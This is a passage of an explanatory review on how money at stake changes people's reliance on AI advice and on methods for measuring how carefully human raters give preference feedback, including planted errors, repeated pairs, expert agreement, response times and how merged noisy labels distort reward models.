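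In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) changed the payment without adding feedback. They asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could also answer "I don't know". The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. In three of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned who had access to the advice and, separately, who had money at stake. Those with money at stake earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

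The table shows how each measure changed when money was at stake. In Study 4, the advice appeared without people having to ask for it.

| | Study 2 (812 people) | Study 3 (843 people) | Study 4 (853 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice always shown |
| Right answers with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Right answers without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
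| "I don't know" with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| "I don't know" without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right. The AI was nearly always wrong, so anyone who relied on it less was likely to do better, even if they were no better at judging its advice. In Studies 3 and 4, money had no detectable effect on accuracy among people without AI, so it seems mainly to have made people with AI put less weight on bad advice. Some people may have looked answers up elsewhere, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record this.

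People with access to AI also remained far too willing to answer. Given how the payments were set, anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should have said "I don't know". In Study 3, people with AI advice and money at stake got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, and declined to answer 8%. They lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of half a cent.

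Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no reliable evidence that it did. In Study 3, for example, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. AI access itself had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, and small payments reversed little of it.

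Money also did little to correct people's confidence. In Study 2, those with access to AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 without money at stake and 74 with it, although they got no more than 17% of questions right. People without AI were more accurate but much less confident, at 30 without money at stake and 38 with it.

### Experiments in which people took longer but judged no better

Distrusting the AI helped people answer the film questions. Advice that is usually right but sometimes wrong is harder to use, because people have to decide case by case whether to follow it. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) studied this with a simulated medical task. Online participants looked at images of invented creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease, defined as having at least two symptoms from a list. They first diagnosed 40 images alone, then saw the same images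 in a different order with an AI's diagnoses, of which 28 were right and 12 wrong.

Johnson raised the stakes in several ways at once. People in the low-stakes group expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%, and read that the disease was mild. Those in the raised-stakes group could earn £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. They read that the disease was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and saw a warning on the screen. After exclusions, 24 people remained in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group.

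The raised-stakes group spent longer on its diagnoses when AI advice was available, but was no more accurate. It also accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses, with a small to medium effect (r = 0.27). Johnson had predicted higher accuracy and less overreliance. The bonus rules gave people little reason to copy the AI, because someone who did so on every image would have scored 70%, below the 75% needed for any part of the larger bonus.

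Johnson also examined cases in which a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, each extra standard deviation of decision time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping the right answer. This pattern disappeared when the stakes were raised. Johnson writes in the abstract that people increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer, but the estimates suggest that longer decisions were neither better nor worse in the raised-stakes group. Assuming the model treats the low-stakes group as the baseline, each extra standard deviation of time multiplied the odds by about 3.09 × 0.32, or 0.99. Decision time wasn't randomised, and people may have spent longer on harder images.

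With only 52 participants, the increase in overreliance could be due to chance. It's also unclear whether the framing changed perceived stakes. When Johnson asked participants how important the task was, the median answer in both groups was 5 out of 5. The longer decision times show that something affected the raised-stakes group, but it could have been the larger bonus, the tougher accuracy target, the threat to an imaginary patient, or a combination.

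Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a larger sample and tied pay to each answer. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people score about 55%, barely above chance. Each worker made a decision alone, saw an AI's verdict, and then made a final decision. The AI was right about half of the 24 reviews. Workers earned $0.50 for each right answer, and on some reviews they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one.

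When workers could lose money, they spent 40% longer on the first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They also became somewhat worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. This measure fell by 6% on average among people who saw only the AI's verdict, and by 8% among those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. It did not fall among people who saw the review with influential words highlighted, and this group became better at accepting correct advice. The effect of the penalty seems to have depended on how the AI presented its advice.

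The payment scheme gave workers a strong reason to be accurate, but they may have had no way to act on it. With a gain of $0.50 and a loss of $0.80, a person breaks even by being right about 62% of the time. Someone who is right 55% of the time loses an average of 8.5 cents per review, and workers couldn't decline to answer. Several said they guessed because they couldn't find useful clues. The researchers also guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour. If workers knew this, the threatened losses may have seemed less serious.

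In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, Haduong and Smith reached the opposite conclusion, that people used AI advice better when the stakes were higher and, in particular, rejected more wrong advice. That analysis covered 161 people in two experiments. Higher stakes raised the score for correctly resisting wrong advice by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments, and accuracy did not change.

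The current version, from August 2025, reports a new experiment with nearly twice as many people. Each person worked under every payment condition, whereas the earlier analysis appears to have compared different people across conditions. The statistical methods also changed. In *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the later study, Haduong (2025) thanks statistical consultants for making the work more rigorous. In the current version, Haduong and Smith don't explain the reversal. The earlier effect was small enough to have arisen by chance, but differences in design could also have contributed. Neither version found that higher stakes made people noticeably more accurate at this task.

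### Why the results differ

The experiments with AI advice differ in many ways besides the size of the payment. In this table, "wrong advice" means wrong answers or diagnoses from the AI.

| Experiment | What people could gain or lose | Could they check the answer? | Did they learn of mistakes? | Change in response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | $0.20 and a lottery entry per right answer | Yes, by reasoning | After every question | Rejected more |
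| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2–4 | $0.10 per answer, either way | Only from memory or another source | No feedback described | Asked for it less or rejected more |
| Johnson | A bonus of £1.50 or £4.50 for the whole task | Partly, by looking for symptoms | In practice | Accepted more |
| Haduong and Smith | $0.50 gain and $0.80 loss per answer | Hardly | In practice | Accepted somewhat more in two of three groups |

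People's ability to check the answer best explains why the results differ. Shaw and Nave's participants could work out the right answer, and rewards with feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers they rejected. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people could test an AI's suggestion by following the route, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The workers judging hotel reviews had no reliable way to spot a fake, so they could spend 40% longer without finding better evidence. Enke and colleagues saw a similar difference within a single experiment, where the $130 bonus clearly reduced errors only on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

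Johnson's results fit this explanation less well. Participants knew what the symptoms were, practised on images with the right answers provided and could download the tutorial for reference, so in principle they could check every diagnosis. Johnson suggests that the images were so complex that participants doubted their own judgments and, under pressure, deferred to the AI. A task can therefore have a clear rule for finding the answer and still be hard to check.

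Feedback may explain why Shaw and Nave's effect was so large. Higher stakes can help without it, since people answering film questions did slightly better with higher stakes even though they got no feedback. In Shaw and Nave's design, feedback helped people check the chatbot's answers by showing them how often it was wrong. Haduong and Smith withheld feedback after the practice questions to keep trust in the AI constant. They warned their workers that the AI could be wrong, but the workers could not discover during the task that half its advice was wrong.

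Attaching the stakes to each item doesn't guarantee better judgments either, since Haduong and Smith did this and found no gain. A bonus for the whole task can still weaken the incentive, because a single answer may not change the bonus. In Johnson's raised-stakes group, someone who expected fewer than 30 right answers out of 40 had nothing to gain from one more, while someone who expected 33 could gain about 75p if the bonus grew evenly between the two accuracy limits. In Study 3, Marcoccia and colleagues started reminding people of the payment before every question, and the money then had a clearer effect on how often people said "I don't know". They also stopped asking about confidence, so the reminders may not have caused the difference.

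The size of the payment explains little about why results differ between tasks. A bonus of up to $130 did not improve performance on most of the reasoning tasks, while 10 cents per answer was enough to change how people used bad advice about films. Size may still matter within a task. Students in Nairobi spent more time on the problems when offered $130 than when offered nothing, but a $1.30 bonus did not increase their time.

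Pressure may make some people defer to AI, as Johnson proposes, but it doesn't do so in general. In the film experiments, people with money at stake asked for less advice. Time limits have had inconsistent effects. When Haduong and Smith gave workers 30 seconds to earn a bonus, the workers relied more on the AI and made worse decisions, even though they finished in about 20 seconds on average. One worker described going along with the AI on the timed reviews. In Shaw and Nave's second study, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3% versus 74.6%).

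How often the AI is wrong also affects what counts as improvement. When it is nearly always wrong, as it was about the films, people can become more accurate just by distrusting it in general. When it is right 70% of the time, as in Johnson's task, general distrust would lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. A drop in reliance on AI is therefore weak evidence that people are better at detecting its errors, unless they still accept its right answers.

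These comparisons can't prove that the ability to check is the main cause. The tasks differed in their participants, payments and AI systems, and only a few experiments support each explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both the bonus and how easy it was to check an AI's suggestion, but people could solve all the mazes with enough effort. A stronger test would offer the same bonuses for answers people can check and answers they can't, with equally reliable AI advice in both cases.

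### From answering questions to rating answers

The people in these experiments used advice to answer questions, and no one trained a model on their answers. But Haduong and Smith chose their task partly because it resembled the way researchers collect training data. They noted that data collection projects often pay workers by the hour and give them little personal stake in being right. They asked whether some pressure might improve the data and found no consistent benefit.

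In most of the experiments, only the participants' own stakes changed. Johnson came closest to varying the user's stakes by describing a life-threatening disease, but changed the bonus at the same time, and no real patient was involved. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people accountable for their accuracy reduced overreliance on automation, so stakes other than money may have different effects. The experiments don't show how raters would respond to learning that patients, rather than film fans, will use a model.

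No published experiment appears to have varied raters' perceived stakes while they made preference comparisons. An experiment could give two groups the same pairs of answers and the same pay, tell only one group that its judgments will help train a model for pharmacists, and compare how many wrong doses each group catches. Without such an experiment, any claim about how perceived stakes affect preference data is an inference from other tasks.

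Raters also differ from many participants in the advice experiments, who decided alone before they saw any advice and so had a view of their own to defend. Raters usually see the AI's answers before they have formed a view.

This resembles Study 4 of the film experiments, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. People then said "I don't know" in 1% of cases without money at stake and 7% with it, compared with 35% and 39% when they had no AI answer. If raters react the same way, few will use a "can't tell" button, even when they should. Asking how confident they are may not solve the problem, because the people who saw AI answers about films were very confident and usually wrong. But confidence was somewhat informative on Shaw and Nave's reasoning questions, where a 10-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. Confidence ratings may therefore be more useful when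 raters can check the answers themselves.

The same is probably true of raising the stakes. A pharmacist with a drug reference may look up a dose if they believe patients depend on it. A rater without medical training or a reference may just read the answers more slowly. That rater would look careful in a record of time spent, but their judgment would add little information about the dose. A developer therefore can't assume that high-stakes feedback is more accurate than low-stakes feedback, even if the raters worked harder.

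## Measuring how carefully a batch of feedback was given

A developer who has one batch of ratings from film fans and another from pharmacists can't tell from the verdicts which group checked more. To find out, the developer can plant errors, repeat questions, compare verdicts with an expert's, time the raters or count how often they approve. The results of all these methods are also affected by things besides care, such as knowledge, taste or reading speed. The developer must plant errors before the rating starts, so that method can't be used on an existing batch.

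### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a known mistake that a developer puts among ordinary items to see whether evaluators catch it. For example, the developer might change a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in an answer that a pharmacist will review. If evaluators catch 30 of 100 such errors, they probably miss most similar errors in the rest of the batch. The developer also has to count how often evaluators object to sound answers, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

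The catch rate combines how often people check with how often a check finds the error. A rate of 30% could mean that every rater checked and found 30% of the errors, or that 30% of raters checked and found all of them. The labels are equally unreliable in both cases. A better reference book would help in the first case, but in the second the other 70% of raters need a reason to check.

In preference data, a planted error can be a pair in which one answer is clearly worse. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the right choice in such a pair should be certain, since a "wrong" choice might otherwise reflect a difference in taste. They also argue that the pair should look like all the others, so that raters can't save their effort for it. To find suitable pairs cheaply, they pick the ones an existing reward model is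 most confident about.

In one trial, 90 online raters each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were tests. Half the raters got test pairs that looked ordinary. The other half got the same pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Among raters with ordinary-looking tests, those who passed both were right on 92.2% of the remaining pairs, and those who failed at least one were right on 81.1%. With the added instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The accuracy gap between raters who passed and those who failed was therefore 11 points with ordinary-looking tests and 7 with the added instruction, but with only 45 raters in each half, chance could explain the difference.

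In this experiment, a reward model gave the safer answer in each test pair a probability above 99.99%, so the pairs were probably easy for people too. A rater can pass such a test by reading both answers once, so passing is weak evidence that the rater would look up a dose. To test whether raters check doses, a developer has to include answers with wrong doses, written by an expert.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Liu, Cai and colleagues told raters that their bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions, so they had a personal stake in every answer. People also miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, as errors become when many are planted. For both reasons, raters may look more careful during the test than they are in ordinary work.

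Pass rates vary widely between projects. *Play Favorites* (2025) planted answers that deserved low ratings, removed raters who repeatedly missed them, and had other people redo their work. Accuracy on these checks averaged over 97% in the final dataset, but that figure excludes the removed raters. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. They concluded that crowdworkers were unsuitable for judging long texts by partly subjective criteria.

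Planted errors are better for assessing a batch of feedback than for assessing one rater. If a rater catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for that rater's true catch rate runs from about 49% to 94%. A hundred raters who see ten errors each give a much more precise average. To compare two settings, the developer needs errors that are equally hard to find in both. Otherwise, film fans might score worse than pharmacists only because a wrong release year is harder to spot than a tenfold overdose.

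### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with a planted error. Claude Code is an AI tool that writes and runs software, and it can ask the user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the command shown in one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

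Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The standard error of this proportion is

√(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053) ≈ 0.0106,

or about 1.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13.6% plus or minus 2.1 points. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for proportions far from 50%, gives 11.6% to 15.8%. Chance in the selection of testers therefore can't explain why so few refused. But the interval doesn't cover the possibility that testers behave differently from people doing their own work.

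Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with people falling into a habit of approving. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody's refusals could be compared over time. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group or explain how it chose when to show the command. If the timing wasn't random, testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

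The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. A programmer who might lose their own database has more reason to read a command before approving it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. It may be more relevant to paid raters, who also judge material that doesn't affect them, although raters spend their whole session judging, while each request interrupted these testers during another task.

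Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures in an announcement that, by default, Claude Code would stop asking most individual subscribers and teams to approve each action, and a low catch rate supports that decision. The counts may be accurate, but the catch rate could be quite different with other commands, and the announcement describes the ones testers saw only as clearly dangerous.

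### Asking the same question twice

Planted errors only work when a comparison has a right answer, and many don't. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose giving raters some pairs twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. In their simple model of attention, a rater judges a pair carefully with probability η (eta), and then prefers A with probability p. Otherwise, the rater picks either option with equal probability.

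If attention and choice are independent each time, the chance of a self-consistent answer follows in three steps. The chance of choosing A is

s = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(2p − 1)/2.

The rater agrees with their earlier label by choosing A twice or B twice, which has probability

s² + (1 − s)² = 1/2 + (η²/2) × (2p − 1)².

Averaged over all repeated pairs, the expected agreement is

1/2 + (η²/2) × E[(2p − 1)²],

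where E stands for the average. The last term measures how clear-cut the pairs are. It is 0 if careful raters are evenly torn over every pair and 1 if they always make the same choice.

If it is 0.5, even a rater who is always careful repeats only 75% of their choices. Agreement of 65% then implies that η is about 0.77, and agreement of 55% implies about 0.45, so a ten-point drop in agreement corresponds to a much larger drop in care.

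Liu, Wang and colleagues use a different formula, 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ is the chance that a careful rater contradicts their earlier choice. This formula appears to contain a slip. The paper assumes that careful raters agree with themselves with probability 1 − δ and careless ones with probability 1/2, which gives

(1 − η)/2 + η(1 − δ) = 1/2 + η(1 − 2δ)/2.

The two versions match when δ is zero. The corrected one also resembles the derivation above. A rater who chooses afresh each time contradicts themselves with probability 2p(1 − p), and substituting this for δ turns 1 − 2δ into (2p − 1)². The paper still has η where the derivation has η². It in effect assumes that a rater is careful both times or neither time, while the derivation allows a rater to be careful one time and not the other.

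These assumptions make a large difference to the result. The table shows the value of η implied by the same 65% agreement.

| | Careful raters never contradict themselves | Careful raters contradict themselves 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Careful both times or neither | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Attention independent each time | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The first column would suit people with firm tastes. Half the population may prefer tea to coffee, but few of them change their minds from one day to the next. People seem less settled about AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged some of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". They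 could also call two answers "about the same", so choosing at random would produce less than 50% agreement. Some reversals may come from carelessness and some from real changes of mind. A developer can't use this test to separate the two without knowing how often careful people contradict themselves.

The method also needs many repeated pairs. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish raters who are careful with 95% of pairs from raters who are careful with 80%, and accepts a 5% chance of mistaking either kind for the other. This takes about 100 repeated pairs per rater under the assumptions in the table's top left cell, and about 530 under those in the bottom right. Pooling the repeats from many raters makes whole batches easier to compare. Even then, if film suggestions are harder to choose between than drug advice, film raters will contradict themselves more often even when they are just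 as careful.

The test's most serious weakness is that careless raters can still be consistent. A rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice, so the test gives an η of 1. Swapping the two answers on the second showing exposes raters who always pick the one on the left, since they will contradict themselves every time. Raters who go by length will still pass, so the developer also needs to plant pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.

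The coin flip is also only an assumption about how careless evaluators answer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but they would have refused about half if they had flipped coins. People who weren't paying attention probably approved by default. When evaluators compare answers, they might default to the longer or more confident one.

Another common model of unreliable raters uses the rationality parameter, which shrinks the gap between two answers' scores. If one answer leads by six points and the parameter is 0.5, the rater picks it about 95% of the time. In the attention model with η at 0.5, the rater picks it 75% of the time. A rater with a low rationality parameter errs mostly on close calls, while an inattentive one also misses glaring errors. Planted errors that range from obvious to subtle could show which model fits a batch better.

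### When there is no opinion to repeat

People can also contradict themselves because they never had a firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of response that a developer could mistake for a real preference. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A *constructed preference* is one that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important, so it may change with the wording. A *measurement artefact* comes from the rating process, for instance when a rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer.

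Different tests detect different problems. Showing the same item again later can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. Reversing the order of two answers can reveal raters who take shortcuts. Asking several questions about the same value can show whether someone has a coherent position on it. None of these tests detects raters who understand the instructions differently from each other. If one person consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass.

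Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these ideas to two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores on a scale up to 100. They looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. A third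 gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

These shares describe only cases that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether a prompt gave people anything to have an opinion about. A score of 10 for a friendly greeting could come from someone with no view of greetings or from someone who wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but people who pass one check may still be careless with other items.

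In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were, and the wording affected their scores. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons between prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. If inconsistency reflects low scrutiny, careless ratings would push the average towards leniency instead of only adding noise, which is a problem for the coin-flip model. But part of the gap may be an effect of the scale, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average.

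For a question about a drug dose, a non-attitude is ignorance, and a rater who guesses may choose differently the next time. When self-agreement on such questions is low, a developer should therefore find out what the raters knew before concluding that they were careless.

### Agreement with experts and other raters

Comparing raters with an expert avoids some of these problems, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will disagree with a careful pharmacist whenever the longer answer is wrong. In the attention model, the expected rate of agreement is

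1/2 + (η/2) × E[(2p − 1)(2pₑ − 1)],

where pₑ is the expert's chance of preferring A. Here η isn't squared, because only the rater's attention is in doubt. If the expert and careful raters have the same probabilities and the average is again 0.5, a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert only 75% of the time. Agreement of 65% then implies an η of 0.6.

The main drawback is how much expert checking this requires. Using four preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell careful raters from careless ones. For three of the datasets, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 labels per rater. The fourth needed far fewer because its better answers were more obvious. They point out that if each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company with enough experts to check several hundred of them could have the experts do the labelling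 instead. A developer who only wants to compare two batches can spread one expert sample over all the raters, which requires far fewer expert labels.

Experts disagree too, so treating one expert's verdict as the truth would penalise some careful raters. *Play Favorites* collected three expert ratings for each item in a test set and accepted any score between the lowest and the highest. This allows for honest disagreement, but when the experts disagree widely on an item, almost any score will pass.

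When no expert is available, developers often compare raters with one another, but honest raters can disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. They did well on identical pairs, giving the top score in 15 of 16 judgments in one round, and their ratings were stable when they later saw pairs again in reverse order. Yet they agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form, which people can judge more objectively. The raters were probably careful but had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

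A developer who removes everyone who disagrees with the majority may therefore remove careful people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, dropped one annotator after the qualification test. This person had passed the attention checks but barely agreed with the others on one of the two questions (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance). The checks told annotators which answers to select, so passing them showed that this person was reading the comments, but not how carefully they judged them. Nobody can tell from these two measures alone whether the annotator was careless or had an unusual view.

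High agreement isn't proof of care either. If all the raters in a group prefer longer answers, they will tend to agree with one another, and each will tend to give the same ratings when judging the same answers again. Shared habits like this are likely when everyone works under the same time pressure or believes that little depends on the result. A batch of carelessly rated film suggestions could look more reliable than a batch in which pharmacists disagree about a difficult case.

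### Time per item

Time is the easiest measure to collect, because most rating software can record how long people take. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, so someone who chooses after ten seconds can't have read both. When people take long enough to have read both answers, their times are much harder to interpret. The experiments with higher stakes showed that people can take longer without catching more errors.

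Quick answers can also come from careful people. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues note in *ResponseRank* (2025) that people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. A pharmacist may reject a tenfold overdose at a glance and then spend five minutes on two nearly equal answers. Response times also depend on reading speed, answer length and task difficulty. The researchers therefore compared times only within groups, such as labels from the same person.

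Even so, response times were not useful when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a set of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They trained reward models with extra information about how strong each preference was. Using agreement between annotators for this raised scores on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over standard training, while models that used response times did poorly. The annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and give reasons, and the researchers suspect that this extra work obscured the link between time and preference. They used time to measure strength of preference, but a developer who uses it to measure scrutiny faces the same difficulty.

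Long times are ambiguous because the timer keeps running during breaks. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers. The researchers left out times unusually far from the median to limit the influence of breaks and distractions. This is sensible for estimating the cost of the work, but when measuring care, it could exclude someone who spent twenty minutes finding the right dose. Recording whether raters opened a reference would help, although some people open the right page and still follow wrong advice.

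### Acceptance rates

An acceptance rate is the share of outputs that people approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the tool proposes before starting work. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex and examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but neither figure measures care directly. Users would reject 3% of commands if 3% were dangerous and they caught them all, but also if 20% were dangerous and they caught only 15% of those. To interpret a rejection rate, the developer has to know how often rejection was the right response. Anthropic itself considers most commands safe and routine, so careful users would also approve most of them.

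Users reject about 3% of all commands in everyday work. If they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as testers did in the experiment, and never rejected safe ones, about 22% of commands would have to be dangerous to produce that rate. This is implausible, so most rejections probably have other reasons, such as users wanting the tool to try something else. Some refusals in the experiment may have had similar reasons, since late in a session testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, not far above the everyday 3%.

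Plans differ from commands in ways unrelated to how carefully users check them. A programmer may reject a safe and workable plan because they prefer a different design or want to change one step. Plans also come up less often than commands, and many people find them easier to follow than a line of code. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had also created rules that let some commands run without asking. The 3% therefore covers only the commands that users still had to approve, which may not resemble the rest. It would be fairer to plant equally serious mistakes in plans and commands and compare how many of the mistakes users caught in each.

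The same problem affects the thumbs-up rates that developers collect from chatbot users. A 95% approval rate for film suggestions could mean that the suggestions were good, that users didn't check them, or that people with complaints didn't bother to rate. Developers can't easily plant errors to find out, because real users would get wrong answers, which could hurt someone asking a medical question. Users also rarely see the same answer twice, which rules out most tests of self-consistency.

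Developers can instead ask experts to check a random sample of answers, including ones that users didn't rate. Suppose pharmacists find errors in 5% of all answers about drugs and also in 5% of those with a thumbs up. A thumbs up would then be no evidence of accuracy, though it might still reflect tone or style. If only 1% of the approved answers contained errors, users would seem to have noticed many of the mistakes. The developer still wouldn't know whether users had looked up the dose or had disliked badly written answers that were also wrong.

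## What one reward model learns from merged feedback

Suppose a developer finds that the evaluators in one batch were careful and those in another were hurried, but merges the batches anyway. The reward model is then trained without any record of which batch each verdict came from. The effect depends on what kind of mistakes the hurried evaluators make. Evaluators who are only less reliable when hurried will still pick the better answer more often than not. But if hurry makes them favour answers that look good, they will tend to make the same kind of mistake, and training on more of their labels will reinforce the wrong ranking.

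### Hurried evaluators who are only noisier

The rationality parameter, usually written β, multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

When β is 0, an evaluator chooses at random. Suppose β is 1 for careful evaluators and 0.25 for hurried ones. If A leads B by two points, careful evaluators prefer A 88% of the time and hurried ones 62% of the time. The standard formula has no β, so a model trained only on labels from hurried evaluators would infer a gap of 0.5 points instead of 2. The table shows the gap it infers from mixtures of careful and hurried evaluators' labels.

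| Share of careful labels | Preference for A | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 0% | 62% | 0.50 |

A stays ahead in every mixture because an average of two numbers above 50% is also above 50%. The same is true of any single pair that both groups judge, if β is above zero for both groups.

The smaller gap still weakens the effect of training on the assistant. Under the penalised objective, training multiplies the assistant's odds of giving A instead of B by exp(gap/τ). With τ at 0.5, that factor is about 55 for careful labels alone and about 4 for the mixture with 20% careful labels. The developer could compensate by lowering τ if merging shrank every gap by the same proportion, but gaps shrink unevenly when careful and hurried evaluators judge different pairs.

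Uneven coverage can even reverse a ranking. For example, three answers to one question, A, B and C, might have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Only hurried evaluators compare A with C, and only careful evaluators compare B with C. A's lead of 2 over C looks like 0.5, while B's lead of 1 over C still looks like 1. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although evaluators in both groups usually picked the right winner. More labels on the same two pairs would not help. If people also compared A with B, as often as the other pairs, A would come out narrowly ahead even if those people were hurried too.

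*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives another example of how much the choice of pairs matters. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no answer beats both of the others. If the dataset contains only the first two comparisons, the reward model ranks A first.

A similar distortion can affect how a reward model weighs the qualities of an answer. Liu and colleagues explain that when a reward model adds up weighted features of an answer, training it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. Suppose a correct dose is worth two points and a clear layout one. Evaluators can see the layout at a glance, so β is 1 for pairs that differ only in layout. Checking a dose takes work, so β is 0.25 for pairs that differ only in the dose. The model then learns a weight of 0.5 for the dose and 1 for the layout. It scores a neat answer with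 the wrong dose half a point above a messy answer with the right one, although the neat answer's true score is a point lower. This happens even though none of the evaluators preferred wrong doses, because their judgments were noisier about doses than about layout.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one fixed value for all feedback. In their simulations, a robot inferred what a person wanted from that person's choices. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a robot that overestimated β treated mistaken choices as strong evidence of what the person wanted. Instead of assuming a single value, a developer can estimate β for each source of feedback.

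### Hurried evaluators who lean one way

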